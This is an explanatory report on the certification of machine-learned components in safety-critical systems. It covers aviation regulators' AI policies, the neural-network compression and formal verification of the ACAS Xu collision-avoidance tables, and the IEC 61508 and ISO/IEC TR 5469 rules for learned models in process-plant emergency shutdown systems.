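The FAA has so far done less to develop separate AI rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours working within the existing certification system, starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" models, which continue to change in service.

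In its roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, while EASA describes its Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". The difference matters because a crew can hold a human colleague responsible for a mistake, but responsibility for a network's mistake has to lie with its maker, its operator or the pilot. EASA's own conference paper raises the question of who remains responsible when a system acts alone.

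The FAA was in the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, evaluates current methods for checking learned functions and finds that people are still unsure how to certify them with confidence.

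### Learned functions in the air

EASA and the FAA do not appear to have approved any learned function for safety-related use on board a certified aircraft. EASA is working on applications, however, and by 2023 it was using its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the existing rules don't cover.

EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify one of these projects, an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft, in early 2026, with continued safety assessment in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No announcement of an approval seems to have followed, and in September 2026 EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something people were exploring.

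Traffic detection is a sensible place to start because pilots flying by sight already have to look out for other aircraft. If the system misses one, they are no worse off than without it, as long as they keep looking. That is hard to guarantee, because a pilot may well look out of the window less often after a hundred flights on which the system spotted every aircraft first.

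## Neural networks in place of collision-avoidance tables

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for large unmanned aircraft, chooses each manoeuvre by looking up the situation in a table of scores. The table is too big for many certified aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks as surrogates that approximate it.

The developers can compare this surrogate with its reference at every point where the reference has a value. Such a complete comparison is unusual, and it isn't possible for models of boiling water or systems that detect pedestrians at dusk. This surrogate should therefore be easier to approve than most neural networks with a safety-critical role on an aircraft.

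### Six hundred million scores

ACAS Xu can order climbs and descents as well as turns, but most of the neural-network research concerns the turns. Once a second, the system picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no action needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

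The designers compute the table in advance by dynamic programming. They set a large cost for a near-collision and small costs for alerts and changes of direction, and they estimate how likely each aircraft is to turn or fly straight. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of the situations it may lead to one second later, assuming the system gives the best advisory from then on:

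Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the advisory, R is the reward (negative for a penalty), T is the probability of each next situation s′, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores converge.

Suppose the system deducts 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for ordering a turn. If flying straight on leads to a near-collision 2 percent of the time, "clear of conflict" scores about −20. If a weak left turn cuts the risk to 0.5 percent, it scores −5 − 1 = −6, so the system orders the turn.

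*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with five scores for each of 120 million situations. The designers had already reduced the table by a factor of 180 from an original that took up hundreds of gigabytes. At four bytes per score, the remaining 600 million scores still need 2.4 GB.

Any phone can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers want ACAS Xu to run on older computers. These have no formal memory limit, but Julian and colleagues thought that anything under 120 MB would work.

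The researchers first tried simpler surrogates. A linear formula was useless because its typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. One large neural network needed only 2.4 MB and differed in 2 percent, but it ran 50 times slower than the table, which was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second.

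The team therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Only one network has to run for each situation, which made the set slightly faster than the table. In the version that other researchers have tested most, each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 parameters. The 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB in total, which some sources round up to 3 MB.

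### Training for the right advisory

In flight, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at −6.0 and a weak right turn at −6.5, and two networks are trained to approximate these scores.

| | Weak left | Weak right | Squared error | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −6.0 | −6.5 | | left |
| Network A | −6.4 | −6.1 | 0.32 | right |
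| Network B | −5.6 | −6.9 | 0.32 | left |

Both networks are off by 0.4 on each score, so an ordinary training loss would be the same for both, even though network A turns the aircraft the wrong way.

The developers used an asymmetric loss to correct this. In the version that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out, e is the network's score minus the table's. With five advisories, the penalty is:

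- 160(e² + |e|) if the network underrates the best advisory;
- 40(e² + |e|) if it overrates any other advisory;
- e² if the error goes the other way and so can't change the choice.

The first penalty is four times the second because every situation has one best advisory and four others. Network A's loss is now 89.6 + 22.4 = 112, while network B's is still 0.32. In the 2018 study, a similar loss let the network reproduce 90–94 percent of turn advisories, up from 72–74 percent.

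The system needs a score for every advisory, not just the name of the best one. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. With several intruders, it combines the scores for each. Designers also tune the system by having it add or subtract points in flight, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss made this tuning harder because it widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so a small adjustment may no longer change the choice. The team had to retrain the networks with the adjustments taken into account.

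### Ten million simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues ran the table and three successive versions of the 45 networks through 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. A near-collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| | Near-collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
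|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First networks | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Trained without a sudden jump in the scores | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Also trained with the in-flight adjustments | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first networks had 25 percent more near-collisions than the table, even though their advisories looked much like the table's when the team plotted them side by side. One cause was a penalty of up to 15 points that the table applies to "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty starts abruptly, but a neural network is a continuous function, so it smooths out the jump and loses accuracy elsewhere too. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary software to add it back afterwards.

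The final networks had about 1,451 near-collisions and the table about 1,472 if every encounter counts equally, a difference that chance could well explain. The result supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table on average, but not that they are safer. The team had also used simulation results to decide what to fix, so the final score isn't a fully independent test.

### Proving one answer at a time

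Testing 10 million encounters still leaves most possible encounters untested. For a network this small, mathematical proof can cover some of the rest. The network's only nonlinear step is replacing negative sums with zero, so once you know which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns of zeros, far too many to check one by one.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that searches these patterns systematically and can rule out many at once. The user specifies a range of inputs and an output that should never occur there. The program either finds an input that produces the output or proves that none exists. The paper used the ACAS Xu networks as its case study. One property it checked was that the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

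Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. A network that passes this one by outputting a left turn could still output a right turn a second later and cause the aircraft to hit the intruder. The researchers also checked some of the properties on only a few of the 45 networks.

Researchers can also test whether small changes in the inputs change the advisory. Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They sampled about 1 percent of the regions where every table entry gives the same advisory and measured how much of each region the network also handled consistently. The median network scored 99.7 percent, but the worst scored 67 percent. A lapse may be harmless if the network gives a sensible advisory a second later, so these figures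 don't measure how many lapses would end in a near-collision.

Single-answer checks come closer to a proof of safety when the property they test is better chosen. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) call an advisory "safeable" if the system can still prevent a near-collision afterwards, perhaps by changing its advice. A system that always gives a safeable advisory when one exists will never allow a near-collision it could have prevented. The team trained networks on a simplified system for climbs and descents and ran 42,032 checks. They found 3,957 unsafe advisories, which showed where the networks would need more work. Most were "clear of conflict" advisories given when the aircraft should have acted.

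### Following the whole encounter

A closed-loop analysis includes the motion of the aircraft and tests whether any sequence of advisories can end in a near-collision. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every advisory the network could give there. The researchers then calculate the region the aircraft could reach in one second under those advisories, mark every cell that region touches, and repeat. If the marking stops spreading before it reaches a near-collision, the system is safe under the assumptions of the analysis.

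The method overestimates what can happen, because it counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft could reach only a corner of it. A proof of safety is therefore sound, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

Some of the real systems were still under development and not public, so researchers built open-source imitations. For the turning version, the analysis took 227 hours of processor time and proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, assuming an intruder flying straight at 110 knots and an aircraft flying at 118 knots that turns at exactly the specified rates. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly, until the researchers retrained the networks to give more alerts. It also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by 5 percent.

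In the version for climbs and descents, a pilot who reacted three seconds late could end up in a near-collision, because the network kept reversing its advice. A simple rule against repeated reversals solved this, but average simulation results might not have suggested it.

Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to the small-drone prototype, testing both the networks and the original table. With exact turn rates, they could guarantee 1,000 feet of separation for the networks and 781 feet for the table. When turn rates could vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guarantees fell to 819 and 410 feet, so only the networks could still be proved safe. At 0.2 degrees per second, neither could. This is some evidence that compression did no harm, at least at the one pair of speeds they analysed.

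Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 original networks over their full range of speeds. They started from every possible near-collision and calculated which situations could have led to it one second earlier, repeating this until no possibilities remained or the intruder was more than 10 nautical miles away. To make this manageable, they rounded the inputs to a grid before running the network. They then replayed, using the original networks without rounding, any near-collision they found, so these were not false alarms.

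The researchers found near-collisions within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the network's commands, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one case, a slow aircraft had too little time to get out of the way, which a longer detection range might fix. In a more worrying case, an intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the network turned it back in. There would have been no near-collision without the collision-avoidance system.

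Random simulation was a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. Each batch contained about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but when one was climbing or descending towards the other, there were only about 7 in all 150 million encounters. No simulated near-collision had the unmanned aircraft flying faster than about 270 knots, while the backward search found one at 570 knots.

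| Study | Networks | Speed of the unmanned aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | open-source imitation | 118 knots | safe, with exact turn rates |
| Irfan and colleagues | small-drone prototype | 110 knots | safe, with turn rates within 0.1 degrees per second |
| Bak and Tran | original 45 | 59 to 711 knots | near-collisions found |
| Bak and Tran | original 45, inputs rounded | 592 to 711 knots | safe |

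The last result is of limited use because few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and it holds only if the installed system keeps the rounding. Rounding is still attractive for certification because it turns the network back into something like a lookup table, with a finite number of inputs that engineers can check one by one.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their study doesn't show whether the table would have avoided the same near-collisions. In one case, though, the network seems to be the cause. Its advisory switched from weak left to strong right just before the near-collision, as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

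More recent work tries to extend proofs of this kind. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer link existing proofs about safe control to a network, so that the guarantee has no time limit. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) also accounts for bounded disturbances and numerical rounding on the installed computer, and includes a case study from aeronautics.

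### A network with the table as backup

Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties*, write that networks like these can't be certified for aircraft unless someone verifies exhaustively that they are safe. Damour and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose an easier target. They try to prove where the networks agree with the table, and keep the table for the places where they don't:

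1. Train the networks on the whole table. Holding back test data would make little sense, because the table already contains every entry the networks have to copy.
2. Divide the space between the table's grid points into boxes, so that each box has table entries at its corners.
3. List the advisories at the corners of each box, and calculate every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.
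4. Accept the network in that box if all its possible advisories appear at the corners.
5. Store the table's entries for every rejected box. These entries are the safety net.
6. In flight, have ordinary software find the current box and use the network if the box passed, or the stored entries if it didn't.

Suppose the table gives "strong left" at six of a box's eight corners and "weak left" at the other two. The box passes if the network gives one of these two advisories at every point inside it. If the network gives "clear of conflict" at any point, the box fails and the aircraft uses the table throughout that box.

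The team tried this at one pair of speeds, about 260 and 245 knots, with both aircraft at the same altitude. That left 304,000 boxes. A fast verification program settled the easy ones in about a quarter of an hour, and slower, exact programs took two to three days to check the rest. The stored boxes took up 974 kB for the original networks and about 4 kB for two newer designs.

Covering all the speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slow step would take eight to ten months on the same equipment, though engineers can split the work between computers. The safety net also grows. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 65 MB with one input still fixed, compared with 944 MB for one of the five tables in the version it uses. If each table needs 65 MB, the total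 is 325 MB, which is 93 percent less than the original tables but still well above the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues hoped for.

The networks also seem to need the backup most in the situations that matter most, when the aircraft has to turn. Far from the intruder, nearly every table entry is "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn and raises the average accuracy. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables and found 92 to 99 percent agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent where it orders a turn. The tables they used contain about 450 million situations, against 120 million in the 2018 study, so the networks had probably learned from a different version, which may explain part of the gap.

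The hybrid design makes the certification argument much simpler. The table gives the networks a precise requirement, which most neural networks lack, and it is part of a standard that authorities already recognise. The developer has to show that the networks match the table in the accepted boxes, that the safety net covers the other boxes, and that the switch selects correctly between the networks and the safety net. The switch and the stored entries are conventional software, which existing aviation standards cover.

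Damour and colleagues set this out in a safety case with 120 elements. In it, they raise the objection that matching the standard's data may not be enough, and answer it with simulations that compare the two designs in operation. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) develop a similar argument from the draft joint European and American standard (ED-324/ARP6983), with a disclaimer that the paper reflects only their own views.

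The match isn't exact, however. In the example above, the network may give "weak left" at a point where the nearest table entry is "strong left". Boxes with mixed corners lie along the boundaries between advisories, where a wrong choice is most likely. The table has no entries between its grid points, so its advisory there depends on how the software interpolates. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation method can cause collisions.

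### Copying a table that is sometimes wrong

A neural network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its mistakes. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) looked for such mistakes in ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, whose designers computed its table in much the same way. In their FAA-sponsored study, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they derived formulas for when an advisory is safe if both aircraft otherwise fly straight, and compared them with the table at 648.6 billion points.

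At 15.2 billion of these points, or 2.3 percent, the table's advisory could lead to a near-collision even though a safer advisory was available. In one example, the aircraft was climbing and would have passed through the intruder's altitude safely. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and levelling off put the aircraft on a collision course. The main cause was a poor estimate of timing, which the designers began to correct.

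The 2.3 percent figure probably overstates the danger. The analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system can change it a second later. It also counted every point equally, however rare the situation. Still, the analysis shows that a table accepted as a reference can contain advice that should not be copied.

Suppose a table gives bad advice in 23 of 1,000 situations, and a network disagrees with it in 20 of the 1,000. If all 20 disagreements correct bad advice, the network is wrong in 3 situations. If they all replace good advice with bad, it is wrong in 43. Agreement is 98 percent in both cases, so a certifier who looks only at agreement can't distinguish the better network from the worse one. Requiring perfect agreement would rule out both.

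Requiring the network to agree with the table is still sensible, because it lets the developer rely on the evidence behind the table. That evidence is mostly about average risk and provides little information about any single entry. Proving that the network matches the table shows that compression added no new danger, but the developer needs separate evidence that the table is safe enough. If the designers later correct the table, the developer also has to retrain the networks and repeat the checks on the boxes.

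Boniol and colleagues found a related problem when they tested the tables against the ten properties from *Reluplex*. Four of the properties failed in at least one table, although researchers had verified them on some of the networks. Either the tables give bad advice where these properties fail, or the properties don't describe good advice. A verification program can't determine which, so someone who understands collision avoidance has to decide.

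*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* proposes training a network on the original problem, with more inputs and several intruders, instead of copying the table. This could produce a better system, but the developer could no longer use the table as a requirement and would have to justify every advisory from scratch.

### An exact copy in 12 megabytes

No aviation authority appears to have approved the network version of ACAS Xu. Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented" in 2018, and in 2026 Boniol and colleagues still contrast the proposed networks with the certified tables. Engineers have flown the table version of the small-drone system, and Irfan and colleagues mention plans to fly the network version.

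An alternative to the networks now compresses the tables without approximation. Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in binary decision diagrams, which look up each advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Many branches of a diagram end in the same pattern of advisories, so the computer stores each pattern once and reuses it. This shrinks the five tables from 4.7 GB to about 12 MB. The team checked the resulting program against every table entry, and on an ordinary computer it ran more than three times faster than the networks on average.

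This removes much of the reason for accepting a neural network here, since a certifier would prefer an exact 12 MB copy to an approximate 3 MB one. But the diagrams store only the best advisory for each situation, not the five scores. They can't yet handle several intruders at once, and would presumably have the same difficulty with averaging over uncertain sensor readings. Networks still have an advantage where the scores are needed, because adding them would make the diagrams much larger, while a network approximates all five in the same few megabytes.

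## Learned models in the emergency shutdown systems of process plants

Operators can usually make a chemical plant safe by stopping it, so plants have emergency shutdown systems that act only when normal control has failed. The standards for these systems allow very little use of learned models.

### A sensor, a computer and a valve

Suppose a reactor vessel normally runs at 8 bar and can withstand 12. A sensor sends the pressure to a safety computer. If the reading exceeds 10 bar, the computer cuts the power to a valve in the feed pipe, and a spring closes the valve. The sensor, the computer's logic and the valve make up a safety instrumented function, which protects against one hazard. The ordinary control system, which adjusts the feed and the cooling, is separate.

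Engineers decide how reliable the function has to be from how often the plant will need it and how bad an accident would be. They then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges for functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average:

| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accidents |
|---|---|---|
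| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

Most of the failure probability comes from hidden faults. A valve that has stuck open looks healthy until someone tries to close it. Suppose this happens once in 100 years on average, and technicians test the valve every year. By the time a test finds the fault, it has been there for half a year on average, so the probability that the valve is stuck when the plant needs it is

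1/100 × 1/2 = 0.005

If the sensor has a hidden fault once in 500 years and the computer once in 5,000, they add 0.001 and 0.0001, bringing the total to 0.0061, which is in the SIL 2 range. If the pressure gets out of control once in five years, an accident follows 0.2 × 0.0061 = 0.00122 times a year, or about once in 820 years.

This arithmetic leaves out design mistakes, whose probability engineers generally can't calculate. Each SIL therefore also includes requirements for specifying, writing and testing the software, which get stricter at higher levels. Manufacturers use the general standard, IEC 61508, for their products. Plant owners and engineering companies mostly use IEC 61511, the version for the process industry.

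### Tripping on an estimated temperature

A soft sensor is a surrogate model that uses a plant's available readings to estimate a quantity no instrument measures directly. Suppose a reaction can overheat deep inside the catalyst, where no thermometer survives. A model estimates the temperature there from six ordinary instruments, and the company wants to use the estimate to trip the reactor. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would be hard to justify for this trip function.

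The whole function may fail in at most 10 percent of emergencies. The valve and the computer account for 0.51 percentage points of that. If each of the six instruments has a hidden fault once in 50 years and technicians test it yearly, each adds 1 point, or 6 in total if any one fault spoils the model's estimate. The 6-point figure is somewhat pessimistic, because operators look at these instruments every day and would notice some faults sooner. The model may therefore miss at most about 3.5 percent of real overheatings.

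Even if a learned model's temperature estimates are usually within 2 °C, its record on a million routine readings is poor evidence of how it will perform in a runaway reaction, when the temperatures and flows may be unlike anything in its training data. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than 3.5 percent of overheatings would require 85 independent overheatings without a miss. If each reactor overheats once every ten years, that would take 850 reactor-years of operation.

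A simulation could supply 85 runaways much sooner. But any error in the simulation, such as a wrong figure for the heat of the reaction, would affect all 85. The company could also add a margin by tripping at 220 °C instead of 250 °C. This would cover ordinary scatter, but not a model that reads 60 degrees low in a runaway, and it would cause some needless shutdowns.

A technician can test the pressure sensor by applying a known pressure and reading the result, but can't test the soft sensor this way because nobody can apply a known hot spot to it. The technician can feed the soft sensor last year's inputs and confirm that it gives last year's answer, but that answer may be wrong.

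The company can still install the soft sensor as an extra alarm and claim no SIL for it. This is useful if the alarm warns operators earlier and nobody weakens the pressure trip because of it.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. The standard's only well-known entry on the subject is much narrower than that. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and safety, describes the entry as one row in a list of techniques for designing software architecture, titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard is neutral on the technique at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels.

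The standard's "not recommended" entry for AI is about correcting faults in a running system, which is a different job from estimating a temperature. A developer may still use the technique if they can justify it and the assessor agrees. According to Analog Devices, another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient way to support supervisory actions in systems with several different channels.

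The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than its entry on fault correction. Lundteigen lists four properties the standard requires of safety software that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A soft sensor is built from training data instead of a specification, so a reviewer has no specification to check it against.

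Engineers once raised similar objections to ordinary software. Shutdown logic ran on electrical relays until the 1980s, and when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted they were fit for safety. Software was harder to understand and easier to change than wiring, and its faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave the industry an agreed method for using it, and programmable safety controllers are now normal. Learned models could also become normal, but that method depended heavily on tracing code to requirements, which works no better for neural networks here than in aviation.

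A third edition of the standard is nearly finished. In 2022 the German occupational safety body KAN complained in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the standard had no usable information on AI and that the revision wasn't going to add any. The committee has since changed its approach. IEC's 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts software into three technology classes. The standard would apply unchanged to Class I, and to Class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft provides no such route for Class III.

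The new edition adds little on how to build a learned component. The list of changes to its software part has no item on AI (IEC, 2026). Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the two international standards organisations published in 2024. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its authors classify AI by how much is known about checking it:

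- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components of different classes. The library that performs a neural network's multiplications may be Class I, while the deep network that runs on it is more likely to be Class II or III.

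The report's other scale, the usage level, depends on what the AI is used for. The examples in this table are hypothetical and all concern the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I example | Class II example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | inside the safety system, able to act automatically | a short fitted formula trips the reactor | a small neural network trips the reactor |
| A2 | inside the safety system, with no automatic decision | a formula flags a valve that closes slowly | a network recognises a worn valve by its sound |
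| B1 | only in development, for a function that can act automatically | a formula sets the trip pressure that engineers program in | a network drafts the shutdown logic |
| B2 | only in development, with no automatic decision | a formula ranks accident scenarios for engineers to study | a network suggests test cases |
| C | outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | a formula adjusts the feed | a network adjusts the feed |
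| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | a formula forecasts the electricity bill | a network forecasts sales |

Developers can apply existing standards to Class I at every level. Class II needs additional requirements at Levels A1 to C, and Class III has no accepted method at those levels. The class doesn't matter at Level D, so developers could, for example, use a large language model to translate the staff newsletter on a computer with no connection to the reactor. A model may keep learning in use only at Level D.

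The class depends on the application as well as the model. A small network that recognises a worn valve could be Class II, because engineers can collect plenty of worn valves. A network of the same size that estimates the hot spot could be Class III if nobody finds a convincing way to test it on real overheatings. The report gives no numerical test for the boundary between the two classes, and developers have an incentive to argue for Class II.

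### A successor with requirements

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into something an assessor can apply. It has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC reports that it registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and that the committee vote on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026. None of the parts appears to have been published yet.

The series keeps the scope of the 2024 report. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system that uses AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It applies to all types of AI and gives specific detail on machine learning.

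The new IEC 61508 may come out before the requirements it refers to for Class II models are final. A manufacturer with such a model could work from a draft, but an assessor might reasonably wait for the final version.

### Letting the model run the plant

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by using the learned model only for ordinary process control. The model adjusts the feed and cooling to make more product with less energy, while a conventional sensor, computer and valve can still stop the reactor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes this design among its suggested architectures and gives switching off the power as one possible back-up action. This back-up is simpler than the stored table entries that back up the aircraft networks, because it only has to stop the process.

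The argument for the design is that nobody has to prove the learned controller correct, because the shutdown valve closes if a mistake raises the pressure. But the reactor's safety then depends on two assumptions in the earlier calculation, both of which a learned controller can undermine. The calculation assumed a certain number of emergencies and a shutdown function that fails independently of whatever caused them.

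Suppose the company tolerates one accident in 500 years. With the old controller, the reactor needs its shutdown function once in five years and has an accident once in 820 years, which is acceptable. The learned controller finds that the reactor yields more when it runs closer to the pressure limit. Emergencies become four times as frequent, at 0.8 a year:

0.8 × 0.0061 = 0.00488 accidents a year, or one in about 205 years

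The shutdown function hasn't changed and is still SIL 2, but the reactor no longer meets the company's target. To meet it, the function would need a failure probability of 0.0025 or less, which is also SIL 2, so checking the SIL alone would not reveal the problem. Testing every four months instead of every year would cut the failure probability to about 0.002 and the accident rate to one accident in about 615 years.

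The effect is worse if the controller causes an emergency every month. The yearly test then makes little difference, because the next emergency usually comes before the next test, and nearly every dangerous fault leads to an accident. The three components together have such a fault about once in 82 years. For functions that a plant needs once a year or more, the safety integrity level (SIL) is based on dangerous failures per hour. This function has about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which makes it SIL 1, one level lower than the same hardware had before the change in the controller.

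The controller might also make emergencies rarer, which is a good reason to install it, but the company can take only limited credit for that. Under IEC 61511, the company may not assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than about once in 11 years, unless it builds the system to that standard.

This controller is at Level C in the 2024 report's scheme because it changes how often the plant needs the shutdown function. A controller that is Class III or keeps learning in use therefore has no accepted route, even with a conventional shutdown system behind it. Level D would be hard to justify, though companies may be tempted to claim it, because a model that sets the feed to a reactor almost certainly affects the reactor's emergencies.

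### Shared sensors and fast reactions

If a company saves money by having the controller and the shutdown function read the same pressure sensor, a single fault can cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. Suppose the sensor sticks at 7 bar and the controller's setpoint is 8 bar. The controller keeps increasing the feed, and the safety computer does not shut the plant down because it receives the same 7 bar reading.

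The accident rate now includes every such fault, once in 500 years or 0.002 a year. Even with the old rate of emergencies, the total is

0.002 + 0.2 × 0.0051 = 0.00302 accidents a year, or one in about 330 years

Sharing sensors between the controller and the shutdown system is a problem whether or not the controller is learned, and some rules for industrial equipment require separate sensors for this reason. A learned controller makes sharing more tempting, because it often performs better with more inputs and the safety sensors may be the best in the plant. Sharing the feed valve causes a similar problem, because if the valve sticks open, neither system can use it to stop the feed.

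Engineers sometimes propose a second learned model as the safeguard, although a pressure switch would be simpler to defend. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows for a second model but calls for a justification of how independent the two models are. Models trained on the same records can share a weakness, as car simulators and driving software can, so the technical report suggests using different teams, training data and types of sensor.

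The shutdown can also work as designed and still come too late. Suppose the valve takes 6 seconds to close, and the pressure in a runaway normally rises by 0.25 bar per second. If the shutdown trips at 10 bar, the pressure reaches 11.5 bar, within the vessel's limit of 12 bar. But if the learned controller runs a hotter mixture whose pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, it reaches 13 bar. The failure probability doesn't include this accident because no component has failed.

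As a safeguard, conventional software can limit the temperature and feed rate that the controller may choose. These limits have to come from an analysis of the reaction, not from the model. If they are too tight, they always determine the controller's choices, and the model adds nothing useful.

The company should also treat each retrained controller as a change to the plant and count the trips afterwards. If it assumed one emergency in five years, the chance of seeing three or more in the first two years is less than 1 percent if that assumption is right. Three trips in that time would therefore justify going back to the old controller while engineers find the cause.

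### Certificates and British regulators

Manufacturers usually get their SIL certificates from private companies such as exida and the TÜV group. TÜV SÜD, for example, has certified a safety controller made by ABB. According to Lundteigen, the controller's safety manual forbids loops in one of the programming languages when engineers use it for safety functions. To implement a neural network with 1,000 weights in that language, engineers would have to write out every multiplication or use a certified library function.

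A certificate for the controller doesn't cover a model that runs on it. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 could obscure this, because it allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including Class III. A vendor could truthfully advertise a language model running on SIL 3 hardware even though nobody had shown that the model's answers were safe.

Neither the TÜV companies nor DNV, a Norwegian certifier active in the oil and gas industry, appears to have certified a learned model as part of a plant's shutdown function. DNV's *“State of the Art” for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a study of AI in the petroleum sector for a regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.

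Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most chemical plants there, does not seem to have issued guidance specifically on AI in shutdown systems. Engineers can consult *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body. A former HSE inspector contributed to it, but it does not represent the HSE's position.

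According to the IET, British enforcing authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety where necessary, normally by following standards and recognised good practice. Where none exist, a company may argue from first principles. The IET recommends caution in doing so if the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. It acknowledges that AI methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, and that developers will have to fill the gap with other arguments.

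A British company could therefore try to make a case for the soft sensor without waiting for TS 22440. It would still need evidence from about 85 overheatings, or a convincing reason why fewer would be enough.

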